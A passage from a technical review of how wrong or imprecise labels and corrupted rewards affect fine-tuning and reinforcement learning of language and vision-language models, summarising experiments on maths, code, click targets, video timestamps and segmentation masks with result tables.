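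To test the effect of steps that really are bad, they had the same model write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then fine-tuned the smaller Gemma-2-2B on a mix of these and correct-answer solutions. The table gives each run's best accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the problems without worked examples in the prompt.

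| Training solutions | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by people | 17 |
| Model-written, right answers | 23 |
| Model-written, ordinary wrong answers | 19 |
| 25% flawed throughout | 18 |
| 50% flawed throughout | 14 |
| 75% flawed throughout | 12 |
| 100% flawed throughout | 8 |

The tolerance therefore has a limit that depends on the task. On Countdown, where one wrong operation makes the whole solution wrong, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on correct solutions and only 16% after training on incorrect ones.

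Training on wrong solutions from a model even gave slightly higher accuracy than training on correct human ones (19% against 17%). Chandra and colleagues attribute this to style. At the start of training, the loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the model-written ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 42% and 56%. When Gemma-2-27B paraphrased the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also suggests that closeness to the model's own way of writing may matter more than surface correctness, though it adds that the quality of individual steps also matters.

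The same losses show that Gemma-2-2B initially assigned fluent but flawed solutions nearly the same probability as sound ones. Its loss began at 0.59 on the set made up entirely of flawed solutions and at 0.57 on the solutions with right answers. A loss function that gives less weight to unlikely tokens would therefore have done little to screen out the errors.

### Filtering by the answer

Developers often discard solutions with wrong answers before SFT. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. For each filter, they generated 63,200 answers, mostly long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of those that passed.

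When Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on mathematics examples whose answers a GPT model had verified, it averaged 61.4% on mathematics tests. Training on a random half of the examples gave 64.8%, and training on all 63,200 gave 65.6%, with standard errors of about one point. For code and science, too, no filter improved results enough to justify discarding data, so they left answer filtering out of their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

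In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected solutions gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. This doesn't mean that a wrong solution is as good as a right one to the same problem. Filtering removed more than half the data, including a disproportionate share of the long solutions to difficult problems, because hard problems get more wrong answers. Replacing the wrong solutions with right ones, instead of deleting them, might well help.

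### When fine-tuning copies an error

The experiments differ in model, task and scoring, so they can't show exactly how much each condition contributes, but three differences in the data explain most of the apparent conflict.

The length of the label matters because SFT spreads its loss over every token. In Du and colleagues' addition problems, the label is only the answer, so a wrong label has no correct part to learn from. Yu and colleagues' solutions average 1,337 tokens, of which only a few are the final answer. Most of the remaining tokens show how to set up a problem and carry out a calculation, which the model can use on other problems even if this final answer is wrong. Speech transcripts are closer to the addition problems because every word is part of the answer, and SFT reproduced nearly all of Whisper's wrong words.

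Repetition of the same error matters even more. Each of Misra and colleagues' training sets contains one type of error, always in the first equation or always in the last. If every solution swaps multiplication for division at the same point, a model can learn the swap as a rule and apply it to new questions. The wrong solutions that Yu and colleagues sampled probably contain many different mistakes, with no single one common enough for a model to learn.

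Whether a network learns isolated errors depends on the number of passes through the data. It can learn a one-off wrong sum only by memorising it, and in Du and colleagues' experiment memorisation began after the model had learned to add. Stopping training early therefore avoids most memorisation. It does not protect against a systematic error, because the error forms a pattern that the network may learn as early as the correct patterns.

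Changing the loss can reduce memorisation, but it may also keep the model from learning the form of the solution. Yu and colleagues confirmed the advantage of the loss −p over cross-entropy on short mathematics solutions, averaging 426 tokens. On solutions averaging 9,062 tokens, cross-entropy did better, and accuracy with −p dropped steeply.

Their explanation is that unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, whereas in long ones many mark the points where the reasoning backtracks or tries another approach. Two of the models trained with −p on the long solutions wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, perhaps because they had not learned when to stop. The same two models trained with cross-entropy wrote about 14,000 and 13,000.

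## Experiments that corrupt the answers used for rewards

Misra and colleagues repaired models trained on bad solutions by giving them clean rewards. Other researchers have corrupted the rewards, either by flipping the verifier's output or by replacing the reference answer. Their results range from almost no loss of accuracy to a model that is worse than before training.

### Flipped verdicts

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network instead of a group average to judge whether a reward is better than expected. On a random share of the questions, they inverted the rewards of all four sampled answers, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with no flips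 and at 72.02% with flips on 40% of the questions, but failed to learn with flips on 50%. The theory predicts this failure because flipping at rate p makes J, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, equal to 1 − 2p, which is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

Lv and colleagues suspected that solutions with wrong answers still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model with 0.025 each time it used one of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as solutions grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

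This second experiment makes the first less impressive, because it shows that most of the climb from 5% to 72% did not depend on knowing which answers were right. Checking the answers correctly added only 5.6 points over rewarding phrases, and the run with 40% flips kept 1.8 of those points, or about a third.

The model also probably never saw a flipped question twice, so repetition is unlikely to have reinforced any one error. Training ran for 150 steps of 128 questions, which covers at most 19,200 of the 57,000 training problems.

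In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and scored it by the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. Without noise, training raised the score from 48.7% to 89.0%. When they inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen group of answers, the final score was less than one point lower than without noise at rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. At 40% and above, the drop was substantial. These are averages over a few runs, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

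Inverting a whole group does limited damage because it reverses every advantage exactly. If A is the list of correct advantages, the model receives A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, which averages to (1 − 2p)A. At 20% noise, the average advantage is 60% of its correct size and keeps the correct sign. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out over repeated visits, unlike errors from a fixed wrong label.

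Flips that differ from answer to answer did more harm at the same noise rate. The table gives the final scores of Qwen3 8B with 10% noise.

| What each flip inverts | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's result, for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 |
| One test's result, for one answer | 0.852 |

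Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that flipping single answers would only slow learning. The difference may come from groups in which every answer is right. Inverting such a group changes all eight rewards from 1 to 0, and the advantages stay at zero. If each answer has its own 10% chance of a flip, 57% of these groups contain at least one flipped reward, and GRPO then pushes the model away from a correct answer. These runs had only one or two repetitions for most kinds of noise, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

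Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty of 0.25, without noise, for answers that lacked a properly marked block of code, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may be better formatting. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run.

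Random flips are sometimes more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study trained models for a fixed length, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and without clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Rewards with no correct answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the correct answers altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, using five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

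| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model commonly gives | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each question and kept only the questions where it was wrong. Training on these labels gave 83% of the gain from training on correct ones. When Yu and colleagues used SFT on long solutions with wrong endings, their models kept 94.7% of the improvement. Models can therefore improve after training on wrong answers with SFT as well as with reinforcement learning.

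The gains mostly disappeared with other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with coin-toss rewards or wrong labels. The gains also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, wrong labels and coin tosses each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

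Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. But if those two accuracies had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of only 11.5 points. The coin-toss reward produced a gain of 21.4 points, so something else must have improved too.

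The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards on a model's behavior to clipping. Suppose clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20%. A token with probability 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the limit only cuts off downward pushes. A token with probability 0.02 can reach the limit in both directions. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but after clipping, the pushes on common tokens are upward on average, so the model does more of what it already did most.

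*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in other model families as well, and finds the clipping bias too small for a model to learn anything from it alone. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

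The choice of prompt also affects the results. Before any training, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 5% in Lv and colleagues' tests but 41.6% in Shao and colleagues'. Much of the improvement that Lv and colleagues measured therefore probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form, which it can learn even from a very noisy reward.

### Checking that the wrong labels are wrong

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were right. Some problems had several correct answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the listed answer written in another form.

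They then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge the labels that still seemed wrong. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 labels by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on this set than after training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong labels, every share they tested reduced accuracy, and the average drop grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

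They conclude that the earlier findings of robustness are invalid because the noisy data contained correct answers. Those answers explain only part of the difference in results. Wrong labels lowered MATH-500 scores by 5.0 points in *Spurious Rewards* and by 9.0 in their experiment. If losses grow evenly with the noise rate, going from 84% to 100% wrong labels should lower scores by only about 1.5 points, so other differences between the experiments probably contributed. Correct answers among the labels also can't explain the gains from coin-toss rewards, which use no labels.

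Zhu and Kang describe what happens in training as a "confirmation bias loop". Each wrong label is the answer that the model gave most often before training, so the model earns rewards for it from the first step. Each reward makes that answer more common, until other answers, including the right one, are so rare that they would earn nothing even if the label were later corrected. Consistent with this account, average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, and entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are, was 9% lower.

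The loss of variety also showed in the tests. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on clean labels.

Labels drawn at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 did far more damage. The model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, even though Zhu and Kang stopped the run early. This is surprising, because most such labels should be inactive and give no reward. The few accidental matches may have provided the only training signal. A lone match among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.9, and training on it makes every other answer to that question less likely, whether right or wrong. The data had no correct labels to counteract these updates.

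Zhu and Kang also tried five changes to GRPO with half the labels wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests at once, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. The reasons differ, but each method seems poorly matched to this kind of error:

- Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. This restores some protection against labels that the model finds unlikely, but these labels are its favourite answers.
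- DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal. That removes the questions where a wrong label had no effect and keeps those where it did.
- TIS adds to DAPO a correction for small differences between the copy of the model that samples answers and the copy in training, which have nothing to do with labels.
- SAPO adapts the clipping limits, and so changes the size of the updates but not which answer they favour.
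- PGFC adjusts rewards for a known error rate. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, but it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

### Which models tolerate wrong labels

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs and grids. They replaced a share of the correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models on mathematics and science, and Qwen models on the graph tasks, got clearly worse once 50% of labels were wrong.

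The models that coped badly also learned their training questions fastest. Rahman and colleagues define *saturation* as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. After that, the answers within most groups receive equal rewards, so the model learns little from them. The table shows training on only eight mathematics questions.

| Model | Step at saturation | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) |
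|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama quickly reached a perfect reward by memorising the eight answers. Its training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of label noise, so it memorised wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its result. Its solutions were less *faithful*, meaning that their steps supported the final answer less often. For example, a solution that correctly works out a class size of 18 and then answers 36 is unfaithful. Rahman and colleagues had a language model grade solutions for faithfulness, and on mathematics Llama's correct answers followed from the steps much less often than Qwen's did.

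Faithfulness matters when labels are wrong, possibly because a model whose answers follow from its working can match a wrong label only by making a mistake in that working. Correct labels on other questions discourage such mistakes. A model whose answers don't have to follow from its working can memorise the wrong label instead.

The amount of data each model needs also helps explain the results. Qwen learned nearly as much mathematics from eight questions as from 2,048. With 70% of 2,048 labels wrong, it still had about 600 correct ones, far more than it needed. Llama needed at least 512 questions to improve much. With half the labels wrong, it still had 1,024 correct ones, so a shortage of correct labels doesn't explain its decline. The wrong labels probably harmed its training.

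Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama more tolerant before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics questions, either with long reasoning that ended in a correct answer or with the final solution only. They tested both the original base model and a copy first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the long reasoning made solutions more faithful and delayed saturation.

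Rahman and colleagues conclude from all their experiments, which also included training on eight questions and on majority-vote labels, that SFT on explicit reasoning is necessary. For wrong labels, the extra pretraining seems to have mattered more than the kind of SFT. With 70% of the labels wrong, the original base model made no meaningful progress after either kind. The copy with extra pretraining improved modestly after SFT on final solutions and most after SFT on reasoning. So the best results came from clean SFT followed by noisy reinforcement learning, the reverse of the order in Misra and colleagues' experiments.

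### Displaced click targets and wrong pet breeds

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, corrupted labels for models that take images as well as text. In one task, the model reads an instruction and a screenshot and chooses a point to click. It earns a reward if the point falls inside a labelled box. Xu and colleagues made a label wrong by moving the box to a random place that did not overlap the true one. In the other task, the model names the breed of a cat or dog from 37 options, and a wrong label is another breed chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy (%) of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on correctly labelled test images.

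| Wrong training labels | Click targets | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| 0% | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| 50% | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| 100% | 71.0 | 54.7 |

With half the labels wrong, the model kept about four-fifths of its gain on breeds and half of its gain on clicks. The breed results fit Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, which puts the limit on uniform noise at about 97% for 37 options. At 80% noise, accuracy still rose, to 64.7%. At 100% noise, where the right breed never appears as a label, accuracy fell below its starting point.

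Xu and colleagues attribute the tolerance on clicks to what they call self-gating, meaning that inactive labels produce no update. But wrong labels also did harm, since adding between 50 and 250 of them to 500 correct labels lowered accuracy from 82.2% to between 77.6% and 80.8%. The test has 500 images, so a difference of two points could be chance, though all five runs fell below the result with only correct labels.

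They repeated the click experiment with three other models. The last column gives the share of the gain from training on clean labels that remained when half the labels were wrong.

| Model | Before training | 0% wrong | 50% wrong | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2 | 75.4 | 61.2 | 63% |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 45% |
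| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 48% |

The weakest model lost 22 points and the strongest lost 6, but both kept about half their gain. The strongest model lost fewer points because it had less to learn, so its smaller loss is not evidence of greater tolerance.

The paper's own remedy changes how varied the model's outputs are during training. The first 800 of 1,000 steps also reward high entropy, so that the model keeps trying different answers instead of settling on a wrong label. The last 200 steps reward low entropy. With half the click labels wrong, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.2%. It made no difference on pet breeds, and it lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 32.8% to 25.2%. With all the click labels wrong, it still raised accuracy from 71.0% to 75.8%, a gain that must come from better use of what the model already knew.

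### Why the results differ

The type of noise accounts for much of the disagreement between studies, as the theory suggests. Random flips and repeated wrong labels also affect the variety of a model's answers differently. With 40% of verdicts flipped, Plesner and colleagues' model solved fewer problems on the first attempt than the model trained on clean verdicts (75.6% against 81.4%), but as many within 16 attempts. In Zhu and Kang's study, training on wrong labels reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so a better-controlled test would apply flips and wrong labels at the same rate to the same model and questions.

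Type of noise does not explain why Rahman and colleagues found Qwen so tolerant, since they and Zhu and Kang both used the model's own wrong answers. The choice of questions may. Zhu and Kang's labels come from questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the wrong label began with more probability than the right answer. Rahman and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16, spread evenly over that range. If it was right 12 times, the wrong label could match at most 4 answers. On many of their questions the model therefore started out preferring the truth, which is the condition under which clean questions can outweigh wrong labels in the theorem from *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*

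The training rewards support this. Wrong labels raised the average reward in Zhu and Kang's runs, because the model already favoured those answers, but wrong labels lowered it in most of Rahman and colleagues' runs.

The two studies also measure tolerance differently. Rahman and colleagues test whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of clean training. A model that gains 25 points, when clean training would have gained it 30, is robust by the first standard but damaged by the second. Reporting peak scores, as Lv and colleagues do, makes noisy training look better still, because Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong labels peaked about a third of the way through its run and then declined, while the clean run kept improving.

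The starting model matters at least as much as the noise rate. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model learned with 40% of rewards flipped, but their Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. At that rate J is still 0.4, and *Rate or Fate?* predicts only slower learning. The same Llama model lost less than a point from 10% flips in Plesner and colleagues' programming test, so its weakness may be confined to mathematics or to heavier noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so published results probably overstate how well reinforcement learning tolerates noise across models in general.

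Easy or familiar tests understate the damage from wrong labels. If a model can reach 70% on MATH-500 by answering in the right format and recalling problems it has seen, label quality affects only the last few points. On AIME, where neither helps as much, wrong labels lowered scores by up to 11.4 points in Zhu and Kang's experiments, compared with 8.6 on MATH-500. A run that rewards only the format is a useful control. Compared with that control, training on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels did not improve the model's mathematics.

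## Imprecise boxes, masks, clicks and timestamps

Most of the wrong labels in the corruption experiments were entirely wrong. Labels for locations, such as boxes in images and intervals in video, are more often imprecise. The case for reinforcement learning is strongest with such labels, because a reward can measure how far an answer is from the label, while the usual SFT loss depends only on the probability of the label's exact tokens.

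### Near misses

In *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers 3.0 seconds when the label for a time in a video is 2.9. The answer is practically right, but SFT penalises the mismatch heavily. Matching tokens can even rank a worse answer above a better one. If each character is a token, 2.1 shares two of its three tokens with 2.9, while 3.0 shares only the decimal point, although 3.0 is eight times closer.

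Rewards for locations often use *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the size of the overlap between the answer and the label divided by the total size of the region they cover together. Size means area for boxes and masks, and duration for video. IoU is 1 for an exact match and 0 when the answer and the label don't overlap.

Suppose an event in a video lasts from second 10 to second 20, but the annotator marked 9 to 21. The correct answer, 10–20, shares 10 seconds with the label, and the two together cover 12, so its IoU with the label is 10/12, or 0.83. The table shows four sampled answers and the advantages GRPO would compute for them from the loose label and from an exact one.

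| Answer | IoU with loose label (9–21) | Advantage | IoU with exact label (10–20) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 0.83 | +0.50 | 1.00 | +1.04 |
| 9–21 | 1.00 | +1.22 | 0.83 | +0.37 |
| 12–20 | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.80 | +0.24 |
| 15–25 | 0.38 | −1.49 | 0.33 | −1.65 |

Even with the loose label, GRPO makes the correct interval more likely, which SFT on 9–21 would not do directly. But the overlap reward only reduces the effect of the annotation error, because GRPO still pushes harder towards the loose interval, and a model that copies the label exactly earns the highest reward.

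A threshold can remove the effect of the annotator's mistake. If an IoU above 0.5 gets a reward of 1 and anything lower gets 0, the first three answers get 1 and the last gets 0 with either label. But the reward is less precise, because 12–20 misses the first two seconds of the event and gets the same reward as the correct answer.

Supervised training can also give credit for near misses. A regression loss grows with the distance between the predicted number and the labelled one, so predicting 2.9 when the label is 3.0 incurs only a small penalty. According to *Tempo-R0* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), most of the smaller specialised networks for finding moments in video train with such a loss. Even cross-entropy can teach a model, over many examples, that nearby times are plausible, because annotators mark similar moments at 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0. The heavy penalty for a near miss comes from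 token-by-token cross-entropy, and a developer can avoid it without reinforcement learning.

### Outlines and clicks

Acuna, Ling and colleagues (2018) made this argument before RLVR, in *Efficient Interactive Annotation of Segmentation Datasets with Polygon-RNN++*. They trained a network to outline an object by placing the corners of a polygon one at a time. They objected that cross-entropy penalises a corner that lies on the labelled edge if the annotator put no corner at that spot, so they used it only for the first stage of training and then rewarded the network for the IoU between its shape and the labelled one.

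On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the second stage raised average IoU from 65.4% to 67.2%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, or from training the network with its own earlier corners as input. Acuna and colleagues also softened the cross-entropy targets when they adapted the network to new kinds of image, so that positions near the labelled corner received some credit.

The finished network's car outlines had an average IoU of 79.1% with the labels, slightly above the 78.6% agreement between people that Acuna and colleagues cite. A network can exceed human agreement by averaging out annotators' random slips or by learning habits that the dataset's annotators share, and a reward for overlap with the labels encourages both.

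*GTA1* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) makes the same argument about software agents that click on screenshots. Earlier models mostly learned by SFT to predict the exact centre of a button or link, although a click anywhere on it works. GTA1 samples eight clicks and gives a reward of 1 to each click inside the labelled box.

Yang and colleagues had the model also predict the whole box, which the task doesn't need, and rewarded the IoU. This lowered its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test on high-resolution professional software, from 50.1% to 42.2%.

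GTA1-7B has no SFT version trained on the same data. The SFT model Jedi-7B scored 39.5% on the same test screens, but it had different training data and a different starting point. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model already trained to operate computers. On the easier ScreenSpot-V2, that model scored 89.7% before the click training and 92.4% after.

GTA1 also relied on cleaner labels. Some boxes in its data missed their targets because of animations or slow rendering, so Yang and colleagues ran a separate detector on each screenshot. They discarded a label if its IoU with every detected element was below 0.3. This filter is lenient, since a box of the right size can be just over half its width too far to one side and still pass.

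Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and its labelled box is the same size but 53 pixels too far to the right. The centre of the box is 103 pixels from the button's left edge, so SFT trains the model to click just outside the button. The click reward accepts positions from 53 to 153, which include the right-hand side of the button. If the model's clicks range from 40 to 60, only those beyond 53 earn a reward, so training moves the clicks to the right. Once they all fall inside the labelled box, every advantage is zero and they stop moving, quite possibly while still on the button. An IoU reward would keep rising until the predicted box matched the misplaced one.

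This tolerance ends when the labelled box doesn't overlap the true box at all, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment with randomly moved click targets.

### Timestamps in video

In video temporal grounding, a model reads a description of an event and gives the interval in which it occurs. Time-R1, a 2025 model, learned this task through GRPO on 2,500 examples, with rewards for IoU and correct format. A common measure is the share of answers whose IoU with the label is above 0.5. Zheng and colleagues report that this share rose from 53.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 60.8% for Time-R1 on Charades-STA, a set of videos of indoor activities. On ActivityNet Captions, which has more complex activities, it rose from 13.6% to 39.0%. The gains show that the reward works, but the figures don't include a comparison with SFT on the same examples.

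Zheng and colleagues trained their own model on those 2,500 examples, first to imitate prepared reasoning that leads to high rewards and then with GRPO. It reached 64.8% on Charades-STA, compared with 63.3% for a version that used ordinary SFT as the first stage. GRPO apparently followed in both cases, so the result compares ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

*VideoTG-R1* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-matched comparison, with SFT and GRPO run on the same examples. The paper studies incomplete labels, such as when an annotator marks waves hitting rocks at the start of a video but misses the same event at the end. To find such cases, Dong and colleagues cut out the labelled interval and asked a model how long the event appeared in the rest of the video. The model flagged at least 39% of the examples in each of eight datasets.

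The table gives average IoU (%) on two test sets from outside the training data. The last row has the results of training on examples the model did not flag.

| Training examples | Charades-STA, SFT | Charades-STA, GRPO | ActivityNet, SFT | ActivityNet, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.3 | 55.4 | 26.4 | 38.1 |
| Random 10% | 31.2 | 53.8 | 25.0 | 37.4 |
| 10%, unflagged only | 39.4 | 55.3 | 30.2 | 39.8 |

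With dataset size held equal, removing the flagged examples added 8.2 and 5.2 points with SFT, but only 1.5 and 2.4 with GRPO. SFT on the filtered tenth of the data also beat SFT on the full dataset. Incomplete labels therefore seem to do more harm under SFT than under GRPO, although the filter may also have changed the mix of events in the data.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward having a narrow range, while cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Credit for near misses can't be the reason, because an answer that picks the unmarked occurrence doesn't overlap the label and gets no accuracy reward. If all eight sampled answers pick that occurrence, GRPO teaches the model nothing about location from the example. SFT changes the model most on such an example, because the model gives the labelled interval a low probability.

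Incomplete labels account for only part of GRPO's lead. With a tenth of the data, the lead fell after filtering from 22.6 to 15.9 points on Charades-STA and from 12.4 to 9.6 points on ActivityNet. Something else probably hurt the SFT runs. After SFT on all the examples, 40.1% of answers on Charades-STA had an IoU above 0.5, well below the 53.6% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model without training, though differences in prompts could explain some of the gap.

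### Loose masks and a frozen module

A mask marks every pixel of an object, so annotators have many chances to be slightly wrong. *Sfumato Supervision* (Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin, 2024) compared the original COCO masks with the more careful LVIS masks for the same photographs. The average IoU over about 58,000 matched objects was 0.82. For large objects, it was 0.88 over the whole mask but only 0.63 within a narrow strip along the edges. A reward based on whole-mask IoU therefore changes little when the edge of a large object is wrong, whether in the label or in the model's answer.

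*Seg-Zero* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error in RefCOCO and its variants, which pair descriptions of objects with masks. In a random sample of 100 labels, almost 70% had imprecise edges and 5% gave the wrong size for the object. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which fine-tuned their segmentation modules on these masks, had adapted to the errors. If so, those methods would score well on test masks with the same errors, while Seg-Zero's score would understate the quality of its masks.

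But reinforcement learning trains only one of Seg-Zero's two parts, the language model that reads the description and produces a box and two points. A separate segmentation model, SAM2, uses these to draw the mask. SAM2 stayed frozen, so it could not have learned loose edges from this data under any training method. If Liu and colleagues had trained SAM2 with an overlap reward against the same masks, it might have learned them too, so their argument is really about which module to train.

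They also compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using SAM2 in both cases. On RefCOCOg, the source of the training data, average IoU was 70.4% before training, 70.8% after SFT and 73.2% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. On ReasonSeg, where the descriptions are indirect, the figures were 47.6%, 44.9% and 51.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore did better with imprecise labels, but without a run on precise ones we can't tell how much of its lead comes from tolerating loose edges.

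Seg-Zero's rewards all use thresholds. A box earns 1 for an IoU above 0.5 and another 1 for being within 10 pixels of the labelled box, while the points need only be within 100 pixels of the labelled points, on images 840 pixels wide. When Liu and colleagues replaced the thresholds with graded scores, average IoU fell from 73.6% to 70.2% on RefCOCOg and hardly changed on ReasonSeg (53.8% and 54.1%). So the thresholds didn't reduce precision here, perhaps because the 10-pixel rule required more accurate boxes than the IoU rule did.

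### Several right places to click

A label can be exact and still leave out other correct answers. On a shopping site, a product's picture and name often open the same page, but a dataset usually records a box around only one of them. For *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that clicked all over the pages of two web applications and recorded what each click did. In the first application, 17.7% of the working targets either had pixels outside the box that did the same thing or had dead areas inside it. In the second, an online shop, 31.2% did.

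They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO on 1,589 items from the first application. For 313 of these, about a fifth, another element had the same effect as the labelled one. In one version of the reward, only clicks in the labelled box counted as correct. In the other, clicks on any equivalent element also counted.

If four of eight clicks land on the labelled link and four on its duplicate, the first version gives them advantages of +1 and −1 respectively, although all eight are right. Still, the two rewards led to average accuracies over three runs that were within 0.23 points of each other on all four test sets.

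This may be because nothing consistent distinguishes the labelled copy from the others. On 96 held-out items whose instructions matched several equivalent elements, every trained model achieved the right result every time, but chose the labelled copy only 27–29% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe the box reward on these items as label noise that averages out. There was also little room for improvement, since the model had succeeded on 92% of these items before training. All the runs used GRPO, so they don't show whether SFT on the same boxes would have done worse.

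### Errors in one direction

Label noise doesn't average out if the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose every interval in a dataset starts and ends two seconds late, so an event at 10–20 seconds is labelled 12–22. An IoU reward is then highest for 12–22, and a model that learns to maximise it will also predict intervals two seconds late.

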